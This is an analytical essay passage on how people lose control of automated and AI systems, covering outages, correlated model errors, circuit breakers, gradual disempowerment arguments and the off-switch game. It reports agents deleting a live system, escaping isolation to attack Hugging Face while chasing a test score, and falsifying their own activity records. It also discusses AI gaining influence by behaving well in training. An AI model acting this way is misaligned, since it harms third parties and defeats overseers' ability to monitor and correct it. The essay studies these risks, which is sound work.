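Software finds DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly drew up new lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the lists into use, so that the others could carry on if one failed. Late on 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

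1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer lists, and a faster Enactor put the newest into use.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newest list with its old one.
4. The faster Enactor, which was clearing out old lists, deleted the one now in use.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB had no addresses left, and the deletion had also prevented any Enactor from installing new ones. Perrow's theory describes this well, because each Enactor followed its rules and the collision would not have happened without the extra copies. Leveson's theory also describes it well, because the delayed Enactor acted on outdated information about which list was in use.

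Engineers identified the DNS records as the source within 50 minutes and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m. This fixed the original cause, but the outage went on for almost 12 more hours. AWS manages its physical servers through temporary leases that need regular renewal. Many leases had expired during the failure, and the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 a.m. engineers restricted incoming work and restarted selected machines, and by 5:28 a.m. they had restored all the leases.

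That left a backlog of network settings. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their settings had arrived, treated some healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m. The event ended at 2:20 p.m., after 14 and a half hours. People stopped it largely by slowing or turning off automation, and AWS afterwards disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could repair them.

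Whether the engineers acted in time depends on how long those affected could wait. An online shop could make up some of its lost sales the next day. But companies also run their telephone lines on AWS, and some of their callers heard busy tones or silence. For any caller who needed urgent help, *H* may have been a few minutes. Servers that were already running kept working, so customers who did not need new ones or the affected services had much less trouble.

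### Agents that were meant to be isolated

None of these three systems had a goal of escaping control. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions could trigger a loss of control even if researchers knew how to give AI systems the right goals, because it is difficult to guarantee in advance that malfunctions will not occur. They recommend examining how a failure could cascade through connected systems before deploying an AI system among them.

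AI agents can also choose steps that nobody specified. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) cites a December 2025 incident in which an AWS coding agent, assigned a routine bug fix, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The paper describes the agent as working as designed, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions. Both explanations can be true, since permissions are one of the controls that keep an agent's choices within safe limits.

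Agents can also create links between systems that developers meant to keep apart. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated but had found a way to exchange messages. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

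METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were mistakenly made impossible. They still tried to get a passing score. METR interprets the attack mainly as an attempt to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The score was a proxy for skill, and the agents pursued it far beyond the test. METR also reports that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, which makes this a case of active loss of control.

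The agents' main message board started on 8 July and the attack on 11 July. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began and a week after it had ended. The timing condition therefore failed at *D* and *U*, and a stop button would have been of little use before OpenAI knew that its agents were the attackers.

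Records of what agents do can shorten *D*, but some of these records were unreliable. The agents researched ways to falsify them, and METR found successful, small-scale falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's figures are approximate because its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

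### When models make the same mistakes

An organisation might use a second model to catch faults that people would notice too late. How much this helps depends on how often the two models fail on different cases.

Suppose three models check the insurer's 120 wrong decisions a day, and each overlooks 10 per cent of them. If their failures are independent, all three will overlook about one error in 1,000, or one every eight days. If they always overlook the same errors, they will miss 12 a day, and the second and third models add nothing. If they overlook the same errors in half of the decisions and fail independently in the rest, all three will miss about six errors a day, 50 times as many as fully independent models would.

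Kim, Garg and colleagues measured such overlap for more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with a similar design tended to share more errors. But larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so buying the checking model from another company may help less than managers expect.

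Some of this agreement may have harmless causes. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree and all be marked wrong. Some wrong answers would also tempt most people. The study does not show how often models would make the same mistake on an insurance claim, where the evidence is longer and messier than in a test question.

Shared models can also link companies that never exchange any data. If five insurers rent the same scoring model and an update makes it misread one hospital's forms, all five will refuse the same patients on the same day. Switching between these insurers will not help the patients, and a regulator looking for one insurer with unusual figures will not find it. However, fixing the model once corrects the error at all five.

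Even a quick fix can come too late. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

### Fast systems that people have made safe

Some fast and dangerous systems run for years with few serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which they called high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, crews rehearse constantly and several people watch the same operation. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can suspend flights on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Carriers combine strict command with local judgement, which Perrow had thought impossible.

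In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the record of the American nuclear forces, which seemed to support the Berkeley group. He found many near-accidents, along with secrecy and pressures that kept the organisations from learning from them. Leveson and colleagues later objected that air traffic control is not tightly coupled, because controllers keep aircraft miles apart to leave time to correct mistakes. If they are right, its success shows that people can lengthen *H*, but doesn't show that they can run such a system safely without doing so.

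The successes also depended on conditions that money and training alone cannot create. Carrier crews repeat much the same task thousands of times and usually see a mistake at once, and their organisation accepts the disruption when they stop. The insurer's reviewers rarely learn that they were wrong, and their software may change every month.

Stock market regulators took a more mechanical approach. In June 2010 the SEC approved *circuit breakers* that halted trading in a share for five minutes on every American exchange if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Such a halt requires a quantity that shows trouble quickly, which in a market is the price, and somebody with the power to stop all the participants together. The pause itself must do little damage, and people must be able to use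 it to check their data and return with new orders.

The threshold that triggers a circuit breaker also matters. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that paused its share markets for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed them for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. It closed the markets twice in its first week, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The regulator then suspended the breaker.

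The insurer could install a similar breaker that holds back all refusals for a hospital whenever their number doubles within an hour, while payments continue. It would have interrupted the loop of split bills by eleven in the morning. It would not help the patients in the rural district who have gradually stopped applying, because their refusals never rise suddenly. A breaker would be harder to build for agents that work across many companies, because their actions do not all pass through one exchange and there is no single figure, like a price, that could trigger it.

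## From single pipelines to society: the argument for gradual loss of control

Circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, but people can also lose control gradually. The insurer may have replaced most of its clerks over many years, with a good reason each time, so that nobody could say when it happened. The *gradual disempowerment* thesis extends this argument to society. If hospitals, banks, courts and ministries all replace people in the same way, people could end up with little influence over any of them, even if every machine follows its instructions.

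### Where the argument comes from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this argument in a 2019 blog post, *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can test which messages win a voter over, but it can't test in the same way whether her vote will bring about the kind of society she wants. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between these goals and those that are hard to measure. In this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would make citizens feel safe by hiding their own failures. For a while people would notice and choose better measures, but eventually this task would become too complex for them, and they would hand it to machines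 as well.

His post applies the problem of proxies to a whole society. He also expects that people may never agree that things have gone wrong, because many of them really will be getting richer.

The post also describes a faster failure, "going out with a bang". Training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves, since such systems would behave well in training to gain it. They would stay useful until a war or a cyberattack made many automated systems fail at once and people could no longer recover, which would be an active loss of control. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems.

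*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, adds competition to the argument. In his story of the "production web", software companies sell an assistant that recommends profitable business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that use it negotiate faster, so their competitors have to adopt it too. The most automated companies come to trade mainly with one another and need nothing from outside. Regulators lose track of them, and nobody can prove harm in court because their goods are so cheap. By the time people agree that these companies do not serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production then uses up farmland and drinking water, which people need but machines do not.

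Critch tells this story in three versions, all with the same ending. In one, engineers automate their own jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster. Critch calls such a process *robust* and *agent-agnostic*, meaning that it continues if somebody drops out and does not depend on who takes which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, whose members can change places or briefly wander off and still all arrive. If he is right, repairing one company's AI would change little, because a competitor would take the company's place, and people would have to reduce the competitive pressure instead.

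*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes two ways AI could kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. On the usual, *decisive* view, one overwhelming event would do this. On Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* view, smaller harms, which people normally discuss as ethical or social problems, build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, if each harm reduced the largest shock a society could survive by 2 per cent, 35 harms would roughly halve it. The distinction describes how a catastrophe could happen and does not establish whether one will.

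Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the thesis its name in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They added an account of why institutions serve people today, and of how people who lose influence over the economy could also lose it over culture and the state. A profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, stresses that the AI systems in this scenario follow human directions and deceive nobody. This makes it a passive loss of control, unlike Christiano's "bang".

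Together, these works support an argument with five premises:

1. AI will come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions on which institutions depend.
2. Institutions serve people partly because they need people.
3. Companies and states that keep people in these roles lose out to those that replace them.
4. Weakened institutions will not correct one another.
5. Past some point, people cannot undo the change.

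If all five are true, people permanently lose most of their influence over their own future.

### How much work AI will take over

Earlier machines replaced particular skills, and people moved to other work. A sufficiently general AI system could learn the new work as well, which is the main reason to think that this time people may have no other work to move to. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI had spread faster than the personal computer and that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026.

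But using a chatbot once a week is very different from handing over one's job to it. Bengio and colleagues also report that adoption is very uneven and probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They call the systems' abilities "jagged" because systems that could answer expert science questions still had trouble counting objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long task.

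Such gaps can make people more important. If software did 95 per cent of the work on each claim at no cost, a clerk who did the remaining 5 per cent could handle 20 times as many claims, and the insurer could not settle any of them without her. Her influence would last only until software could do her part too, and she would need enough time to do it properly. The premise therefore depends more on whether the gaps close, and in which jobs, than on the share of tasks that AI performs.

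### Why institutions serve people

Following Kulveit and colleagues, 80,000 Hours lists several things that keep large institutions roughly in line with human interests, including votes, consumer demand and the need for human labour and thought. Oil states offer the best evidence that the need for labour matters. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need for healthy, educated citizens than one that depends on taxing their earnings, and many political scientists have linked oil wealth to less accountable government. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect income from AI to have a similar effect.

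People who do the work can also refuse to do it. The clerks whom software replaced in Robodebt might have refused, and a government with a fully automated police force would not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

Norway, the obvious counterexample, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. So institutions can serve people whose labour they do not need. However, Norway's government still relies on human officials, judges and soldiers to carry out what voters decide, and pensioners live among millions of workers who share their interests. Neither case shows what would happen if almost nobody's labour were needed.

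The premise also depends on institutions serving people fairly well to begin with. 80,000 Hours defends this by pointing out that populations, incomes and life spans have grown. But in 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions and concluded that the majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Other political scientists have disputed this, partly because rich and middle-income Americans want the same thing on most questions. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary people have less influence to lose than the thesis implies, and much of the loss happened without AI.

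### What competition costs a careful company

Suppose a clerk costs the insurer $200 a day. Having 286 clerks read all 12,000 claims would cost $57,200 a day, or $4.77 per claim, whereas six reviewers would cost $0.10 per claim. If the average claim is $1,000 and the insurer makes a $30 profit on it, keeping the clerks would take almost a sixth of that profit. A rival without clerks could offer lower prices or buy the company.

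Competition could lead to this loss of control even if nobody is reckless. In 80,000 Hours' account, the first companies and politicians to adopt AI benefit from it, which encourages their competitors to adopt it too. Later, a company's share price may fall when its board overrules its AI system, because the system had the better strategy. Christiano expects that states that slow down would fall behind economically and militarily.

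How quickly a cautious country would fall behind depends on how much faster AI makes its rivals grow. If the cautious country grows by 3 per cent a year and a rival by 5 per cent, the rival needs 36 years to double its size relative to the cautious country, which leaves plenty of time to reconsider. If the rival grows by 30 per cent a year, it needs only three years. The premise that cautious countries fall behind is therefore much stronger if growth is explosive, but nobody has yet seen an economy grow like that for long.

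Competition can also reward care. Critch mentions research on aviation which found that companies sometimes race to the top on safety, and he expects competition to work differently from one industry to another. The $4.67 difference puts the insurer at a disadvantage only if its rivals don't have to pay it. A law that required every insurer to have people read refusals would raise all their costs together. Countries stopped factories from competing through child labour in the same way. Critch's version with the strict regulators is meant to answer this point, since companies can move to a country without such a law. But a health insurer has to sell its policies where its patients live, so it can escape a national law less easily than a factory that exports its goods.

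### Whether institutions would correct one another

A regulator, a court, journalists or parliament may step in when a company harms people. Suppose each of the four independently catches half of all serious abuses. Together they would catch about 94 per cent. If AI weakened each so that it caught only 20 per cent, the total would fall to 59 per cent. If all four also relied on the same software and overlooked the same abuses, the total would be only 20 per cent.

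This could happen in several ways. A regulator that cannot keep up with automated companies may have to use the companies' own tools. Newspapers that depend on clicks for revenue may let software choose their stories. Christiano expects legislation that only seems to solve problems, backed by increasingly convincing stories about how well things are going. 80,000 Hours adds that rich companies have always influenced governments, so an economy that stopped serving people could lead the state to stop serving them too.

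Past failures give some reason for optimism. In Robodebt and the Michigan and Dutch scandals, one institution eventually corrected another, even though the government had automated part of its work. AI could also strengthen the institutions that correct others. A newspaper with three reporters could use it to search a million documents that they would never have time to read.

These corrections took years, however, and came from institutions that still depended heavily on people. They show that automating one institution does not disable the others, but the premise concerns a situation in which all of them have changed, which has no historical precedent. Institutions also differ in what they gain from exposing one another's failures. An opposition party benefits from exposing a minister whether or not software wrote the minister's speech, as long as the party can still win elections.

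### When the change becomes irreversible

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined society delegating its work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then humans would have no other way of getting the work done, and the system could stop anybody who tried to reverse the change. Almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them machines, would also oppose reversing it.

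RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, gives similar reasons why control would be hard to regain: AI systems in control would have to decide to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many different decision-making structures would be expensive and complicated.

Loss of skills can make automation hard to reverse even if the system does nothing to prevent it. Suppose the insurer wants its 286 clerks back, each skilled person can train two newcomers a year, and a tenth of the staff leave annually. Starting with its six reviewers, it would have enough clerks after four years. If none of the six can still judge a claim without a score, nobody can train the newcomers and the insurer must hire skilled people from outside, but other insurers may have lost the same skills.

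An economic model described by MIT has a tipping point of this kind for knowledge in general. People who study a problem themselves also add to what everyone knows. Accurate AI advice saves them the effort, so they contribute less, and below a critical level shared knowledge no longer sustains itself. In the model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, while very accurate AI makes them worse off. The result is theoretical and depends on people learning less without finding other ways to add to shared knowledge.

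Dependence alone does not make a change irreversible. Modern cities would struggle badly after a week without electricity, yet governments regulate power companies, break them up and replace coal with wind. The world also stopped making most of the gases that damage the ozone layer, although refrigerators everywhere relied on them. In both cases people could replace one part while the rest kept working, and the industry could not take over the government. Anyone who claims AI will be different must explain why people could not reverse the change in stages. Christiano's answer is that the system could stop them, but this assumes that machines would resist, which the rest of the argument does not require.

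### RAND's model of shrinking human influence

People disagree about these premises partly because they have no common way to measure influence. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose one based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement settles a decision, whatever the others want. It is *minimal* if removing any one member would end this power.

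In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members who agree can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. (Groups of four or five can also decide, but they contain more members than they need.) The table shows what happens as AI systems replace human members.

| Members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
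| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

As AI systems replace members of a five-person committee that decides by majority vote, the share of three-member majorities that are all human falls much faster than the human share of seats. The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human majorities. After the second, the remaining humans can still outvote the AI systems, but only if all three agree. After the third, they need at least one AI vote to pass anything.

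Moon and Boudreaux's April report proposes three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership. In the example, the minimal coalitions always have three members, and every member belongs to six of the ten. Only the composition changes, so an auditor who checked only the size would miss the change.

The report also names three ways people lose influence. The table illustrates *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems gain a part in decisions. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part. If the committee shrank from five people to three and then to one, the smallest coalition would shrink from three members to two and then to one, all of them human. The third is agenda control, in which software shapes which options people see. If an auditor counted only votes, agenda control would not change any number in the table.

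Moon and Boudreaux formally define the end state as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. A committee with three AI members does not meet this definition under the voting rule alone, because two people and one AI could still win a vote. But if the three AIs always agree, one of them never joins two people to outvote the others. The three can then be treated as one member with three votes. That makes the AI bloc the only minimal coalition, and it decides every choice, so the committee fits the definition.

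Whether an end state with a single minimal coalition is alarming depends on who belongs to that coalition, because the number of coalitions does not show who has lost influence. A jury that must be unanimous to reach a verdict has a single minimal coalition, made up of all its members, and nobody would call this the end of human control. A committee that has shrunk to one person also has a single minimal coalition, but everyone except that person has lost influence.

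Applying the model to real institutions will be harder. If an AI member votes as its owner instructs, the table shows a machine holding power that belongs to a person. The model alone also gives no estimate of how soon institutions might reach the end state, or how likely that is. In the interview, Boudreaux suggests watching trends such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system may make. However, a fall in overrides may only mean that the recommendations have improved.

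### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a rival account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that it will change society over decades. The term does not imply small effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

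Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. New methods can appear within months, but adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and laws change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. The insurer could rent a better model at once, but it would still have to connect the model to its records, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy its regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The intensity of use has presumably risen since then.

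Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI without perfectly aligning it or approving its every step. Engineers control dangerous machines through methods such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions, fail-safes and circuit breakers. Companies have good reason to use these methods, because an AI system they cannot control is a poor product. As AI takes on more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more human jobs to consist of specifying what it should do and supervising the results, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to tending machines. They doubt that competition will always reward carelessness, citing self-driving cars, where companies with weaker safety records have tended to do worse.

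The demand for supervisors may be the weakest part of this account because supervisors, like the insurer's six reviewers, can be present without having effective control. The gradual disempowerment thesis could hold even in a labour market full of supervisors if most of them did little more than sign off on decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that their other forms of control do not depend on a tired person reading every decision.

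Slow diffusion does not refute the thesis either, since a gradual loss of control could also take decades. But it weakens the claims about competition and irreversibility, because people have more time to notice harm and write laws. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, concentration of power, erosion of trust and democratic decline matter more than sudden catastrophes. Kasirzadeh's accumulative view starts from much the same harms, but the two sides disagree about whether they could add up to damage from which humanity cannot recover.

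### Would loyal AI advisers solve the problem?

80,000 Hours lists an objection that accepts that AI will have a much larger role. If people avoid the other dangers of AI, they will have highly capable systems that do what they want and can also help them deal with disempowerment. In the production web scenario, an AI chief executive that truly served the shareholders would tell them where the company was heading. It could explain that farmland was running out and propose an agreement with rival companies. On this view, people who were warned and able to act would be foolish to let the disaster happen.

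The usual reply is that competition also affects how people use their advisers. A board may begin by discussing every important decision with its AI executive. If these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, the board may tell the executive to stop asking. The executive is loyal in one sense because it obeys, but it now makes thousands of compromises that the board never sees. Small departures from what the owners wanted can also accumulate when AI systems delegate to other AI systems. If each handover preserves 99 per cent of the owners' intent, 100 handovers preserve about 37 per cent. This calculation assumes that nobody checks the result against the owners' original wishes, but a loyal system would have a reason to check.

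All the boards might prefer a slower race and still be unable to agree on one. Loyal advisers could help by drafting agreements and checking whether other companies were keeping them, but they could also make each company better at winning the race. I don't think either side has shown which effect would be stronger. Much depends on whether negotiation and enforcement improve as quickly as production does, and on whose wishes the advisers serve. If the best advisers belong to a few companies, those companies' owners may keep their power while everyone else loses it.

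Another objection is that people could lose influence without catastrophe. 80,000 Hours mentions the possibility of a flourishing society run by benevolent AI systems. People might also need only a small share of a much larger economy. If output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything produced today. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless think extinction is plausible, because human flourishing requires substantial resources. Farmland would not grow a hundredfold with the economy, and people would keep their 1 per cent only if somebody still respected their property rights.

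*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption needs a defence because advanced computer chips depend on factories, power grids and international trade, which all rely on working institutions. If disempowerment damaged those institutions early on, it could slow the AI progress that drives it. The process might then stop halfway, leaving institutions that are worse than today's but that people can still change. A defender of the thesis would have to show that AI could keep these institutions productive while they served people less well, as happens in the production web.

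### How likely experts think a loss of control is

In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause an active loss of control, and noted that experts disagree widely about how likely one is. The people who worked on the report also disagree. Its writing group included Kapoor, Kasirzadeh and two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

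That judgement concerned the systems of its time. According to the same report, AI agents could then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The report also warned that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past barriers meant to isolate them and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which shows more capability in practice than one would expect from the February judgement alone. The attack still falls well short of the report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could still shut down its own systems.

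Neither the February judgement nor the July attack settles the question of passive loss of control. An AI system needs considerable skill to escape people who are trying to control it, but people can come to rely on a system as simple as Robodebt. A passive loss of control across a whole society would require much more capable AI, because the systems would have to do most of the work that institutions depend on. But the abilities required would be the ordinary ones that companies pay for, and tests of whether a model can evade its overseers do not measure them. Evidence on passive loss of control would have to come from institutions, for example from how often a ministry still changes a decision when citizens object.

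Surveys of AI researchers do not separate the two forms clearly either. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. These researchers are experts on AI but not on how courts or economies respond to it, which most of the argument's premises depend on. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely gradual disempowerment is, though it wants more people to work on the problem.

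Fairly small disagreements about the premises can lead to wide disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 59 per cent. At 70 per cent each, the figure falls to 17 per cent, and at 50 per cent, to 3 per cent. Even 3 per cent is a high chance of losing control permanently. The calculation covers only this path, and people could lose control in other ways even if one of the premises were false.

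## What makes human control effective

A safeguard is effective if it changes what happens when a system is wrong, and is otherwise nominal. The insurer's organisation chart shows six reviewers between the pipeline and the patients whether or not they are effective, so somebody has to calculate or test what they contribute.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses one of the simplest safeguards, a person who can switch a machine off. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the human, propose it and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

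Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. A perfect reviewer allows the action only when it is good, which raises the value to 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the value is

6 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

A reviewer who is wrong 20 per cent of the time still makes the action worth 3.2. At an error rate of about 43 per cent, the value falls to zero, so switching the robot on is no better than leaving it off. If the reviewer approves everything, the value returns to −2. Managers who switched the robot on only because somebody would be checking it are then worse off than if they had left it off.

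"The Off-Switch Game" by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proves that a robot does best by letting a human veto its action if the robot aims at what is good for the human, it is unsure whether the action is good or bad, and the human always chooses correctly. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. Lightning that switched the robot off at random would give it none, so the robot would gain nothing by staying exposed to it.

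The paper also covers humans who make mistakes. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the robot gains

*σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *p*

by waiting, compared with the better of acting and staying off. Here *p* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and *r* is the average rate at which her probability of consenting rises with the action's true value. Waiting pays when the robot is unsure and her choices depend closely on what the action is worth. If she approves out of habit, *r* is close to zero.

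The more confident the robot is that an action is good, the less a human veto is worth. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting alone is worth 7, and a human reviewer improves on that only if she errs less than about 18 per cent of the time. At a probability of 0.99, the limit is about 2 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

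The main objection to relying on this result is that the machine loses its reason to defer as it becomes certain, even if it is wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that designers would have to strike a balance, because a robot that is too sure of what people want, and knows them to be irrational, has less reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human is the robot's only source of information about the goal. They concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

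The insurer's pipeline does not meet the assumptions. It minimises costs and does not account for any uncertainty about whether low costs are what people want. Its reviewers do not fit the model either. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the human has no incentive to lie to the robot, but a reviewer with an output target may well confirm a refusal that she thinks is wrong.

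These objections concern whether a machine would accept a veto, but the calculation of the veto's value to people applies to any system, including a scoring model that has no goals and cannot resist anyone.

### Supporting the people who review

One way to lower *e* is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's. A reviewer who sees a refusal first may read the file looking for reasons to agree. If she has already written "pay", an auditor can see whether she later changed her mind. The evidence for this measure is mostly indirect. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, which suggests that forming an independent view first might help, but the experiment did not test this. If recording a view adds one minute to the ten, the insurer's reviewers can read 229 claims a day instead of 252. Reviewers may also dislike the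 extra step, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on the machine too much.

Planted errors measure the quality of review and may also keep reviewers alert. Engineers insert fictional patients' claims with wrong decisions attached and count how many the reviewers catch. Five a day would take up 2 per cent of the reviewers' time and yield 100 results in 20 working days. If the reviewers caught 60 of the 100, their true catch rate would probably lie between 50 and 70 per cent. Each reviewer would see only about 17 planted errors, too few to distinguish a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 50. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The method tests only for mistakes the engineers have thought of, which might not include a swapped day and month.

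Unaided practice is meant to preserve reviewers' skill. Reviewers get some practice by recording a view first, but the pipeline has still chosen the claim and written the summary, so they also need to decide some claims from the original file alone. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies conflict, so it is unclear how much skill doctors lose without such practice. Practice on ordinary claims may also do little to prepare a clerk for the unusual ones that come with a serious failure.

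Moving reviewers between tasks or giving them breaks addresses fatigue. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, which suggests that shorter sessions would help, although the study did not compare short sessions with long ones. But a reviewer who moves to a different hospital every week never learns what is normal at any of them.

None of this helps if reviewers are rewarded for approving decisions. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose removing output targets and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the review. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted a clear role, insight into what the AI system could do, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. They felt better about checking borderline cases than about checking everything. Some also liked to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable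 to mark, so reviewers who are satisfied with their work might spend their time on answers with few errors.

These measures improve only the claims that people read. If reviewers caught 90 per cent of the errors in a random sample of 252 claims instead of 60 per cent, they would correct about 2.3 of the day's 120 errors instead of 1.5.

### Limiting what a system may do alone

Limiting what a system can do reduces the harm from errors that nobody sees. Stix and colleagues propose that organisations examine where and for what purpose they use an AI system, which resources it could use to affect the world, and what it has permission to do with them. They recommend giving the system only the resources and permissions its task requires. A model that scores claims, for instance, does not need to be able to move money or edit a patient's insurance record.

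Limits also direct reviewers' scarce attention to the largest decisions. Suppose the pipeline proposes 1,200 refusals a day, of which 250 are for bills above $2,000 that average $6,000, and the other 950 average $200. If a person must approve every refusal above $2,000, the six reviewers can read all 250, which are about 2 per cent of the day's claims but account for 89 per cent of the refused money. A $200 refusal may still be a disaster for a poor patient, and 950 of them add up, so the insurer would also need to cap the number of automatic refusals each day.

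Staged release applies the same idea to new versions. Suppose a new model wrongly refuses 3 per cent of claims. It will make 10,800 wrong refusals in a month if it handles all 12,000 claims a day, but 108 if it handles only 120 a day, and at that volume the reviewers can read every decision. But if the new model is better, most patients have to wait for the improvement. A small trial may also fail to reveal harms that appear only at scale, such as a feedback loop with a hospital's billing software.

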